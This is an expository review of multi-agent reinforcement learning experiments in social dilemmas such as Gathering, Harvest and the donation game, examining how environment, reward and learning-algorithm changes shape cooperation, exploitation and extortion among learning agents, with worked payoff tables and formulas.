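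## Experiments that change the environment and keep the reward

Experimenters can change the environment while each agent keeps learning from its own payoff. They have varied group size, which decided whether selfish agents stripped the field in Commons Harvest, as well as how fast apples regrow, where the walls stand, who plays with whom and what each agent can see. In a well-controlled experiment, an apple is worth 1 point before and after the change. But the change may still substantially alter how much a defector can earn, which makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

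### Scarce apples in Gathering

In Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built in 2017, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent that hits its rival twice with a beam removes the rival from the game for a set number of steps, but the hits themselves don't change either agent's payoff. The researchers varied how long the removal lasts and how quickly apples reappear. Each agent learned from its own payoff for 40 million steps, using a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network). In this game, a defector is an agent that fires often, and a cooperator is one that leaves its rival alone.

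Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce or removed agents stayed out longer. When apples reappeared so fast that one agent couldn't pick them all, an agent gained nothing by removing the other, and agents didn't learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so it's hard to say how much these firing rates would vary if the experiment were repeated.

They then took peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They played these against each other to measure R, S, T and P for every combination of settings. Some settings produced no social dilemma, and most of those that did produced a prisoner's dilemma. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some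 time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

Their other game, Wolfpack, mostly tests the reward, though it is often cited alongside Gathering as a test of the environment. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded. Leibo and colleagues varied this radius and the bonus for catching the prey together. Both are part of the reward function, since the radius determines which wolves are rewarded and doesn't change how the game lets them move. Larger values of both led to more wolves per capture. If that count includes every wolf inside the radius, a wider radius would raise it even if the wolves took the same paths.

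### What halving the regrowth does to payoffs

A simplified version of Gathering shows why scarcity is hard to separate from incentives. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.5 apples per step and the orchard grows one apple per step. Two cooperators get 0.5 apples each per step. A defector facing a cooperator keeps the cooperator out of the game 60% of the time, but loses 0.05 apples per step to aiming. When both defect, each is in the game alone 40% of the time, out of the game 40% of the time, and in the game with its rival 20% of the time, and each loses the same 0.05 apples per step to aiming.

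If the regrowth is halved to 0.5 apples per step, two peaceful agents have to share and get 0.25 each, but an agent that has removed its rival can still pick 0.5. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the case with full regrowth and apples worth half as much.

| World | R | T | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regrowth, apple worth 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
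| Half regrowth, apple worth 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full regrowth, apple worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

Halving apple regrowth turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The defector's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.35, but the payoff from peace falls further, so a defector can now exploit a cooperator, which it couldn't do when apples were plentiful. Halving the value of an apple reduces the payoff from peace by as much as halving regrowth does, but the game remains a stag hunt.

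If agents in the poorer orchard fire more, scarcity may have affected how they learn, or they may have learned the same way as before and responded to a new payoff matrix. An experimenter who reports only the firing rate can't tell which happened.

The Schelling diagrams for the two orchards differ. In the rich orchard, the cooperator's return rises from 0.20 to 0.50 when its rival switches from defecting to cooperating, and the defector's rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so the curves cross. In the poor orchard, the cooperator's return rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and the defector's from 0.20 to 0.35, so the defector gets the higher return whatever its rival does. If the diagrams had looked alike and behaviour had still changed, learning would be the likelier explanation.

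The comparison works only if the policies stay the same, because the diagrams also change during training. Perolat and colleagues drew them for agents that could fire a time-out beam (armed) and agents that couldn't (unarmed), in a single environment that did not change. After 500 episodes, each agent that switched from armed to unarmed lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, such a switch helped the remaining armed agents and hurt the unarmed ones, provided there were already more than five unarmed agents. Anyone who compared an early diagram from one environment with a late diagram from another would therefore have attributed to the environment a difference that training produced.

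Using fixed policies can also distort the measured payoffs. A policy trained where apples are plentiful may be bad at finding them where they are scarce, which lowers its payoff for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Leibo and colleagues' matrices have this weakness. The safest check is probably to draw each diagram twice, once with the old policies and once with policies retrained in the new environment.

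In Harvest, where apples regrow only near other apples, scarcity also changes the timing of consequences. In Perolat and colleagues' version, an empty spot refills with probability 0.05 per step if three or four apples are nearby, but only 0.01 if one or two are. If every probability is halved, an apple that would have regrown after 100 steps takes about 200, and at γ = 0.99 its present value drops from about 0.37 to 0.13. Picking an apple now still gives a reward of 1, but the future apples an agent gives up by picking it are worth about a third as much as before, so restraint is harder to learn from selfish reward.

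Recent studies of scarcity don't establish whether changing the environment alone leads to the exploitation of cooperative agents. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the jobs available to five agents from 12 to 6 per round and predicted that all of them would struggle. Two took on more hard jobs and did them more successfully, while two others shut down in every run. These results are evidence that scarcity affects agents unequally, but they don't measure exploitation. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes a version of Harvest in which an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it is worth and affect how fast its spot regrows, so moving agents between versions of that world can change both the payoff function and the dynamics.

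### Beams, walls and territories

The time-out beam is part of the environment, and experimenters can switch it off. When Perolat and colleagues did so, selfish agents kept exhausting the apples before the episode ended. With the beam, time-outs left fewer agents picking apples, and the apples began to recover after about 1,500 episodes of training. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes this recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, which seems right.

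In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. Across several random seeds, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and gathered more apples than they did. The other eleven stripped the rest of the map of apples, but this agent harvested sustainably inside its territory, because any apple it left to encourage regrowth would still be there for it later.

The eleven unarmed agents picked as fast as they could and gave nothing up for anyone else, so they weren't cooperators. The agent that showed restraint was the one with the weapon. Showing exploitation would also require knowing what each agent would have gathered if all twelve had held back, which the experiment doesn't measure.

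The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls. Three of their maps had the same number of apples in the same positions. On the first, walls divided the field into regions with one entrance each. The second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no inner walls. Payoffs were most unequal on the single-entrance map, where one agent could guard a region most easily. There, the agent that first learned to keep others out earned far more than the rest until they caught up. On the other two maps, learning early brought no such advantage.

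A fourth map had single entrances and one region where the apples stood closer together and so regrew faster. On this map, the other agents never caught up with the one that learned first. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison between the other three maps, because the fourth map differs in how productive the land is as well as in how easy it is to defend.

Walls don't produce apples or points, so changing them is about as pure a change of environment as these experiments offer. It still changes the return from each policy. Guarding a region, for example, brings a high return if the region has only one door and a very low one in an open field. I don't think any experiment could avoid this, because if a change to the dynamics left every policy's return the same, it could affect a learner only by changing how hard it is to find a good policy.

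### A stag that moves at random

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an experiment on difficulty alone. It uses a grid version of the Stag Hunt, with fixed rewards and worlds that differ in how predictable they are. Two agents move on a grid of 25 squares with a stag and two plants. Catching the stag together earns each agent 25, reaching a plant earns 2, and meeting the stag alone gives a reward of −1. The agents start in fixed or random places, the stag starts in the centre or at random, and it either walks towards the nearest agent or wanders. Combining these options gives eight worlds, and the researchers trained pairs of selfish PPO agents five times in each.

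In five of the eight worlds, the agents learned to hunt together most of the time. In the other three, they ended up eating plants and got a combined reward of about 4, when a joint hunt would have given 50. The stag wandered at random in all three. It also wandered in one world where the agents learned to hunt, so random movement made failure likely but not certain. Training for twelve times as long with tuned settings didn't help.

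Yasir and colleagues also produced hunters for the three difficult worlds by first training agents with no payoff for plants. They then played hunters against plant-eaters and averaged the payoffs over 5,000 episodes.

| World | Both hunt | Hunter with a plant-eater | Plant-eater with a hunter | Both eat plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starts, wandering stag | 15.3 | 0.2–0.5 | 1.9–2.0 | 2.0 |
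| Random agents, wandering stag | 10.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.9 |
| Everything random | 8.4 | 0.3–0.4 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.9 |

A plant-eater with a hunting partner gets about 2 when it could have had 8 or more by hunting, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense, just as it isn't in the textbook Stag Hunt.

The researchers interpret the failures as convergence to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Mutual plant-eating is an equilibrium, but by these payoffs it isn't the risk-dominant one. Even with everything random, hunting would earn about 4.4 and eating plants about 2 if the partner were equally likely to hunt or eat plants. Hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than about 19% of the time.

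As a control, they also trained a single policy to run both agents and maximise the combined payoff, and it failed in the same three worlds. A single controller has no partner to distrust, so neither greed nor fear can explain its failure. More likely, two untrained agents rarely corner a wandering stag together, so they rarely learn the value of a joint hunt.

### Choosing partners

Experimenters can also change who plays whom. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) had selfish Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In one condition, agents were paired at random. In the other, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and picked an opponent, who couldn't refuse. They ran the simulation 14 times.

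With random pairing, agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also learned to defect at first. From about episode 2,500, agents could recognise cooperators and sought them out to defect against them, so exploitation rose steeply. But being chosen more often also gave cooperators more chances to meet each other, and some agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation began to fall after about 5,000 episodes, and by 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation.

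By then, most agents played a form of tit-for-tat, copying whatever their current partner had done in its last game. Agents that always cooperated did even better. Punishing a defector goes on an agent's visible record and puts off future partners. Unconditional cooperators kept their records clean while others did the punishing. Agents that explored too little didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

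*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves that a rule about partners can change incentives while the payoff table stays the same. Each agent cooperates with probability x, whoever its partner is, and learning adjusts x. Each round has the incentives of the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. Two agents stay together if both cooperate, and otherwise each draws a new partner at random.

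Let m be the average of x across the population. An agent that defects always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and the partners it keeps tend to be the cooperative ones. Its next partner therefore cooperates with probability m + Var(x), where Var(x) is the variance of x in the population. Over two rounds, the incentive to cooperate is

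$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var}(x) - 2c$$

because cooperating costs c in each round and only the choice in the first can improve the next partner. Take b = 10 and c = 1. If half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the variance is 0.25 and the incentive is +0.5. If every agent cooperates half the time, the average is the same, but the variance is zero and the incentive is −2. Choosing partners is useless when they are all alike.

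The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so over two rounds this formula requires b to be more than 8c. (Russell and colleagues state a looser bound of 4c.) Longer episodes relax the requirement because a good partner stays for more rounds. Their equations also predict that agents will all learn to defect if they always keep their partners or always change them. Even the rule that supports cooperation doesn't protect a cooperator from its first meeting with a defector, though it limits the loss to one round.

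Cooperators might do better if they could refuse partners. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neighbours play only when both agree, so a cooperator can refuse a neighbour that has defected before. The agents in the 2019 experiment could not do this.

### Networks and names

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 selfish Q-learners on networks where they played only with their neighbours. They used 100 networks of each of three types and kept the payoffs the same throughout. In random networks that linked each pair of agents with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Mutual defection was less common in sparse networks and in those with a long average path between agents.

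Sparse networks usually have long paths too, so it's difficult to separate the effect of path length from that of the number of neighbours. One of the three network types helps because each agent starts with four links and some are then rewired, which shortens the paths without changing the average number of neighbours. Defection still rose as the paths got shorter, so the number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. However, rewiring also breaks up tightly knit groups, which may also have contributed to the rise.

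Son and colleagues then let agents choose partners from the whole population and varied what they could see when they played, with 20 runs per setting. When agents saw their opponent's identity as well as its last action, mutual cooperation fell to below 30% of games. Defectors could learn which agents always cooperated and exploit them, while avoiding those that retaliated. When agents also saw the opponent's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation returned to above 50% and was no longer clearly different from its level in the runs without identities.

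Changing the agents that cooperators train with also changes the cooperators. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and gathered there. An index of this clustering was 24.7 when only the cooperators learned and 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. The same trained defectors also had opposite effects on groups of cooperators that had trained with different partners.

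Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, connected agents in Harvest and Clean Up by a graph, but all the agents shared one map, so the graph didn't change who met whom. It determined whose payoffs were added to an agent's training reward, and with what weight. Agents might have a preference for all their neighbours, for example, or only for those with whom they formed a triangle. These preferences changed how often agents fired and how much they cleaned. This is a form of reward exchange, so the experiment belongs with those that change the reward.

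### Gifts that nobody sees

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) introduces a task in which an agent can't observe what its partner has done, unlike in most of the games so far. Two agents each have a locked door, and there is one key. Each agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and once both doors are open each gets another 1. The first agent to use the key must drop it so that the second can open its door. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never had it.

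Nine learning algorithms, each run with ten random seeds, all opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random, and several almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key made no difference in the four algorithms tested this way. When the agents were also given their own last action, one of the four, a simple policy-gradient method, did much better than chance, but the other three still failed.

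An agent gets 0.5 if it keeps the key and 1.5 if it drops the key and its partner uses it, so an agent that keeps the key isn't defecting for gain. Exploitation is impossible in this task because opening the second door rewards both agents, and neither can get more than the 1.5 that mutual cooperation gives. The agents lack a way to connect dropping the key with a reward that arrives later and depends on the other agent.

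### The same reward in two worlds

Gathering gives the most direct evidence that the same reward rule can lead to exploitation in one environment but not another. In every setting, every apple gave 1 point, each agent learned only from its own apples, and the researchers measured payoffs with the same two sets of policies. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in some settings and no dilemma in others. Agents learned the peaceful policies in settings where apples were plentiful and they lost little by leaving a rival alone. Wherever the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, an aggressive partner exploited those policies.

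## Experiments on the learning algorithm as a third cause

In the one-shot donation game, defecting earns an agent c more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. Q-learners have to discover this by trying both actions, and they can keep cooperating if they rarely try defecting. Two runs with the same reward and environment can therefore end differently because the learners differ.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

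An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the higher estimated return with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. Geng and colleagues analysed two such learners that start with identical estimates and update them after every round. Mutual defection is stable, as expected. But the learners can also settle at a point where the estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal and both agents mostly cooperate. This point exists if

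$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.29. The agents cooperate in about 76% of rounds at ε = 0.2 and about 99% at ε = 0.01, according to the formulas.

Suppose both agents prefer to cooperate. They update their estimate for cooperating almost every round and defect only when they explore. Defecting against a cooperator yields a high reward, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, both agents switch to defecting. They then update the estimate for defecting almost every round, mostly against a partner that also defects, so it falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes because they rarely cooperate. Both agents soon switch back, because they are comparing an old estimate of cooperating, learned when the partner cooperated, with a recent estimate of defecting, learned mostly when the partner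 defected. If they explore more, they update both estimates at similar rates, and the cooperation disappears.

Geng and colleagues call this point a pseudo-equilibrium, a resting point on the boundary where the agents' preferred action switches. Neither agent is playing a best response there, since an agent would gain about 1 point per round by always defecting if its partner kept cooperating 99% of the time. Their derivation covers only symmetric starts and updates after single rounds.

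Economists have a similar worry about pricing algorithms that appear to collude. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, cite work that attributes such cooperation largely to exploration rates that shrink to zero during training. They instead kept exploration constant and let each agent see the previous round, which makes win-stay, lose-shift a possible equilibrium. Agents that never stop exploring keep moving between policies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time the agents cooperated.

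They reasoned that agents leave an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which is most likely where the estimates are closest. Agents should therefore cooperate most of the time if the smallest gap between estimates is larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under mutual defection. In the donation game, this requires a discount factor γ exactly twice as high as the value at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. The table shows both conditions for b = 5 and c = 1.

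| Exploration rate ε | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Cooperation should take up most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.50 |
| 0.1 | γ > 0.32 | γ > 0.63 |
| 0.2 | γ > 0.42 | γ > 0.83 |

At ε = 0.3, the second threshold is above 1, so no discount factor would be enough. Meylahn and Schäfer tested their rule in simulations of 200 million rounds, with 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Cooperation among Q-learners can therefore persist under constant exploration, but more exploration makes it harder to sustain.

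### One network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found an effect in the same direction with a neural network. They placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. Both greed and fear were set by a single number, which they varied from 0.10 to 0.40. All the agents used the same deep Q-network, whose only inputs were the last actions of an agent and its neighbours.

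Exploration was controlled by a temperature setting. Agents choose almost at random when the temperature is high, and nearly always take the action with the higher estimate when it is low. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature steadily during training, and varied the starting temperature between runs. They then switched off learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1, with 30 random seeds for each combination of settings.

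Cooperation fell as exploration increased and as the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. It stayed high under harsher payoffs when there was little exploration, but fell rapidly when there was more. All the agents had the same temperature during the measurement, so the drop reflected a difference in what the network had learned, not just random behaviour left over from training. The network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together as exploration increased, which suggests that the agents became nearly indifferent between the two rather than firmly committed to defection.

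Weng and Lee blame the shared network for the collapse in cooperation. It learns from 900 agents in different surroundings, and four cooperating neighbours can mean different things early and late in training. To test this explanation, they added the current exploration temperature and a measure of training progress to the network's inputs. Cooperation then rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. Because these inputs describe the training process and not the simulated world, the comparison is good evidence that the learner contributed to the collapse.

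Their other test is less convincing. Weng and Lee split the agents randomly into ten groups, each with its own network, and report that this eased the collapse. But the grouped agents cooperated much less from the start, so collapse was defined as cooperation below 15% for the groups and below 55% for the single network. They also state in the abstract that random networks of neighbours eliminate cooperation, but in their results the random networks and the grid performed almost the same. Cooperation was low at every level of exploration only in small-world networks, where a few links connect distant agents.

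### When exploration helps agents stop defecting

In some games, more exploration leads to more cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two actor–critic learners in a world with a prosperous state and a degraded one. The prosperous state is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection leads to the degraded state, where both agents get nothing. The world then returns to the prosperous state with a probability of 0.05 per step, whatever the agents do.

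Each agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, and η sets the size of this bonus. Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates in the prosperous state, and let D be the return from cooperating minus the return from defecting. The agent's preference for cooperating, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), then changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z$$

The second term pulls every preference back towards indifference, so an agent can maintain a strong preference for defecting only while defecting earns a sufficiently higher return. Without the bonus, even a tiny advantage would keep pushing the preference further towards defection.

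Geng and colleagues varied η with γ fixed at 0.9. Solving their equations for the four settings they illustrate gives these stable rates of cooperation in the prosperous state.

| Exploration η | Stable rates of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% and nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% only |
| 3 | 52% and nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% only |

At η = 0.5, whether the agents end up cooperating depends on their starting policies, and about half of the possible policies lead to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them do, unless an agent starts with a probability of cooperating of exactly 0 or 1. Once agents try cooperating often enough, the world stays prosperous for longer, which makes cooperating more valuable, so they do it more. If both agents cooperate with the same probability, cooperating becomes the better choice once that probability exceeds about 48%. Too much exploration prevents the agents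 from keeping a preference for either action.

The two exploration studies disagree partly because their environments differ. In Weng and Lee's game, the payoffs are fixed, so defection doesn't degrade the environment. An agent has a selfish reason to cooperate only if its neighbours respond to what it does, and random actions make their responses less reliable. In the two-state game, defection leads to a bad state whoever the partner is, and a pair that defects has to try cooperating to learn the value of the prosperous state.

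Their learners differ too. The equations for the two-state game assume that each agent has its own policy and accurate estimates of its returns, whereas Weng and Lee's agents share one network that has to learn from all the agents' changing behaviour. Weng and Lee's agents also already cooperate when they explore little, while agents in the two-state game need exploration to move away from defection. Sharing a network can't be the whole explanation, since exploration also made cooperation harder to sustain for Meylahn and Schäfer's agents, which had separate tables of estimates and fixed payoffs. Testing Weng and Lee's shared network in the two-state game would help to separate the effects.

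### Small batches and escape from defection

Agents can also escape from defection because their estimates are noisy. A learner often averages a batch of interactions before it updates. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so smaller batches give noisier estimates. In their paper on the pseudo-equilibrium, Geng and colleagues tested the effect in a one-shot Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Both agents started by defecting and explored at a constant rate of 0.1. Agents with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner, while those with large batches stayed in mutual defection.

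When exploration is rare but each batch still contains many exploratory actions, the rate of escape from defection falls with the batch size m approximately as

$$\exp\left[-\frac{m(P-S)^2}{\alpha(R-S)^2}\right]$$

where α is the learning rate. With the payoffs above and α = 0.1, the exponent is −0.625m, so each interaction added to the batch cuts the escape rate by nearly half. The corresponding exponent for leaving cooperation is −40m, which makes the return journey far rarer. Noise favours cooperation here because the game makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium that is harder to leave. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so the result doesn't carry over.

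Batch size also complicates the experiments on networks. Geng and colleagues found that agents in a two-state public goods game reached cooperation sooner when they had fewer links, and attributed this to smaller batches. Removing links therefore changes the environment, but it may speed up cooperation by making learning noisier.

### How an agent extorts a partner that learns

The learners described so far treat their partners as part of the environment. An agent can do better by anticipating how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns, and this gives it a new way to exploit a cooperator.

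In the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a naive learner adjusts its policy towards whatever currently gives it more reward. It learns to defect against a partner that always cooperates or always defects, because its actions don't change what the partner does.

A partner can exploit a naive learner by cooperating with a probability of 0.8 after the learner has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Each time the naive learner cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round. Ignoring discounting, this is a net gain of 0.6, so it learns to cooperate every time. It then averages 0.6 per round and its partner averages 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 1.

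Press and Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them extortion. The victim is right to cooperate with such a partner, because it would get nothing by defecting. Its willingness to learn makes it exploitable. An agent that refused to cooperate for less than an equal share would get less in the short run, but it would give the extorter a reason to offer more.

The extorter has to look beyond its current payoff. Once the naive learner cooperates reliably, the extorter could earn 2 per round by defecting every time, but only until the naive learner adapted. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced a method that takes this into account. In a simplified form, agent 1 chooses its policy parameters θ₁ to maximise

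$$V_1\left(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \alpha\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

The second argument is the partner's policy after its next learning step, and α is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can steer it. This approach, called opponent shaping, requires an assumption about how the partner learns, and that assumption is wrong if the partner is also trying to shape agent 1. From 2022 on, other researchers avoided this problem by training the shaping agent over many of its partner's updates. To do so, they had to divide agents into naive ones that update often and shapers that update slowly. Researchers have since tried opponent shaping on language models.

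### Extortion within a single episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents play 100 rounds of the same donation game and use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier rounds. This memory allows in-context learning, in which an agent changes its behaviour during an episode while its weights stay fixed. An agent can therefore be a naive learner within an episode and, through slower changes to its weights, a shaper across episodes.

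To test the mechanism in stages, the researchers first trained an agent against partners that each followed a fixed rule. Each rule set randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent couldn't see which rule it faced, so it learned to infer the rule from the partner's moves and play a best response. The researchers then froze the agent's weights and called it the fixed in-context learner.

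Next, they trained a new agent only against this frozen one. The new agent learned to make the frozen agent cooperate on unfavourable terms, and it took the larger share of the reward. Weis and colleagues call this extortion for both learning algorithms they used, but only the result with advantage actor–critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, meets the stricter definition of exploitation used here. With A2C, the new agent averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With predictive policy improvement (PPI), the researchers' own algorithm, it averaged about 0.9, which was more than the frozen agent got but less than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

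In the final experiment, two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more and could itself adapt, so both became more cooperative within episodes. Updates to the weights then reinforced this change, and the PPI agents reached mutual cooperation. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The payoffs and the sequence of partners were the same for both algorithms, so the choice of algorithm affected whether cooperation lasted.

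The stages also work together in a single training run. In experiments with ten seeds, agents of both kinds learned to cooperate when they spent half their episodes with another learner and half with random fixed-rule partners. They learned to defect if the researchers removed the fixed-rule partners or told each agent whom it was facing. An agent that knows whom it is facing doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so a partner can't exploit its adaptation to extort it.

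These two comparisons change more than the learner. Removing partners changes who meets whom, and identifying them changes what agents observe, both of which are part of the environment. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the pretraining data when they removed the fixed-rule partners. The experiments show that selfish agents can learn to cooperate from their training partners without any change to the payoffs, but the stages with frozen agents are better evidence of how this happens.

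### Telling a failure to learn from a real incentive

The most direct test is to freeze the other agents' policies and find the best response. In a small game, a researcher can solve Bellman's equation and compare the returns from cooperating and defecting in each state. In a large game, the researcher can train a new agent against the frozen partners. If the new agent earns more by cooperating, defection wasn't a best response, so the incentives didn't cause the original agent to defect.

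The test gives different results for cases that look alike. In Externality Mushrooms, selfish agents did badly even though an available policy would have given each of them a higher return, so they had failed to learn. The agents that cooperate 13% of the time in the two-state game have an incentive to defect, since cooperating against a partner that stays at that rate lowers an agent's return by about 0.94. But nearly full cooperation is also stable with the same settings, so the incentives alone don't explain why the pair ended up defecting. At the pseudo-equilibrium of the one-shot donation game, the agents make the opposite error and cooperate when defecting would give them a higher return.

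A trained best response is only the best policy that one learner found. If the fresh agent also defects, it may have missed the same delayed reward as the original. A researcher can check this by using a different algorithm or by starting the fresh agent with a cooperative policy. If cooperation yields more reward but is hard to discover, an agent that starts out cooperating should continue. The partners are also frozen during this training, so a policy that exploits them may earn little reward once they resume learning.

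Changing all the agents' starting policies is a separate test, which shows whether the game has several lasting outcomes. Meylahn and Schäfer used ten starting points for each setting: one with high initial estimates, one with low estimates, three that matched the possible equilibria, and five chosen at random. They considered a setting to have settled only if the share of time spent in each main policy differed by less than five percentage points between runs. When agents learned slowly and explored little, the runs could still differ after 200 million rounds, so an experiment with a single starting point would have shown only the outcome that start produced.

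Weng and Lee did not train a best response. Their agents share a network and so have identical estimates, as do the two agents in Geng and colleagues' pseudo-equilibrium. The cooperation that Weng and Lee's agents learned with little exploration may therefore also have depended on poor estimates of the payoff from defecting. A researcher could test this by freezing 899 of the agents and training the last one separately on its own payoff. If that agent got a higher payoff by defecting, greater exploration had helped the network learn a real incentive to defect. If it got a higher payoff by cooperating, greater exploration had made the network lose a policy that was in each agent's own interest.

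## Experiments that vary reward and environment together

In Commons Harvest, seven selfish agents stripped the field, while four selfish agents kept the apples growing, and so did seven agents with a self-interest weight of s = 0.29. Suppose that four agents with s = 0.29 would keep them growing too. Then whichever change a designer makes first, lowering s or removing three agents, will prevent the collapse, and the second will add nothing. The order of the changes therefore determines which one looks like the cause, even though the starting and final settings are the same.

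Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made gives each change half the credit. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide joint gains or costs. It doesn't describe what happened in the field, because neither change saved half the apples. When either change is enough by itself, no experiment can determine what share of the result each one caused. Measuring what each change does at each setting of the other is possible, but it requires running all four combinations.

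### Setting up the cells

A crossed experiment, or factorial design, trains agents under every combination of the chosen settings. The experimenter first fixes the payoff rule, so that an apple is worth 1 point in every run. The experimenter then chooses the training rewards, say s = 1, s = 0.5 and a team reward, and the versions of the environment, which should differ in a single rule such as the regrowth probability. With three rewards, three regrowth probabilities, three learning algorithms and ten seeds, the experiment requires 270 training runs.

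The settings should lie on both sides of any expected threshold, because even incentives that simply add up can change behaviour suddenly. The same s also weights payoffs differently in groups of different sizes. At s = 0.29, an agent's own payoff counts about 2.5 times as much as any one other agent's in a group of seven, but only about 1.2 times as much in a group of four. Researchers who vary both s and group size therefore have to decide whether to use the same values of s or the same ratios at each group size.

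In every cell, the experimenter then compares each agent's payoff with what it would get from mutual cooperation in the same environment. The environment has to match because halving the regrowth also lowers the payoff from mutual cooperation. The experimenter reports cooperators' and defectors' payoffs separately, since an average over both would hide exploitation. If every agent in a cell has learned to cooperate, there is no defector to measure, so each cell also needs a test in which an agent trained only on its own payoff joins the others.

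### Reading a two-by-two table

The donation game is small enough to solve with algebra. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5. The reward change lowers the first agent's s from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the second agent selfish. With the environment change, any defection leads to a degraded state, where cooperating gives the partner only 2. Both agents see the current state, have a discount factor of 0.9 and start out defecting. The table shows the first and second agents' payoffs per round after learning.

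| | World fixed in the productive state | State depends on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents selfish | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First agent has s = 0.5 | −1 and 5 | 4 and 4 |

At s = 0.5, the first agent cooperates whatever its partner does. In the fixed world, the selfish partner defects, which is exploitation because mutual cooperation would give each agent 4. In the changing world, the same partner would gain 1 now by defecting but lose 3 in the next round, a loss worth 2.7 now, so it learns to cooperate and the exploitation disappears.

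The main effect of the reward change is its average effect over the two worlds. The interaction is the difference between its effects in the two worlds.

| Measure | Effect of the reward change, fixed world | Effect, changing world | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's payoff | −1 | +4 | +1.5 | +5 |
| Second agent's payoff | +5 | +4 | +4.5 | −1 |
| Total payoff | +4 | +8 | +6 | +4 |
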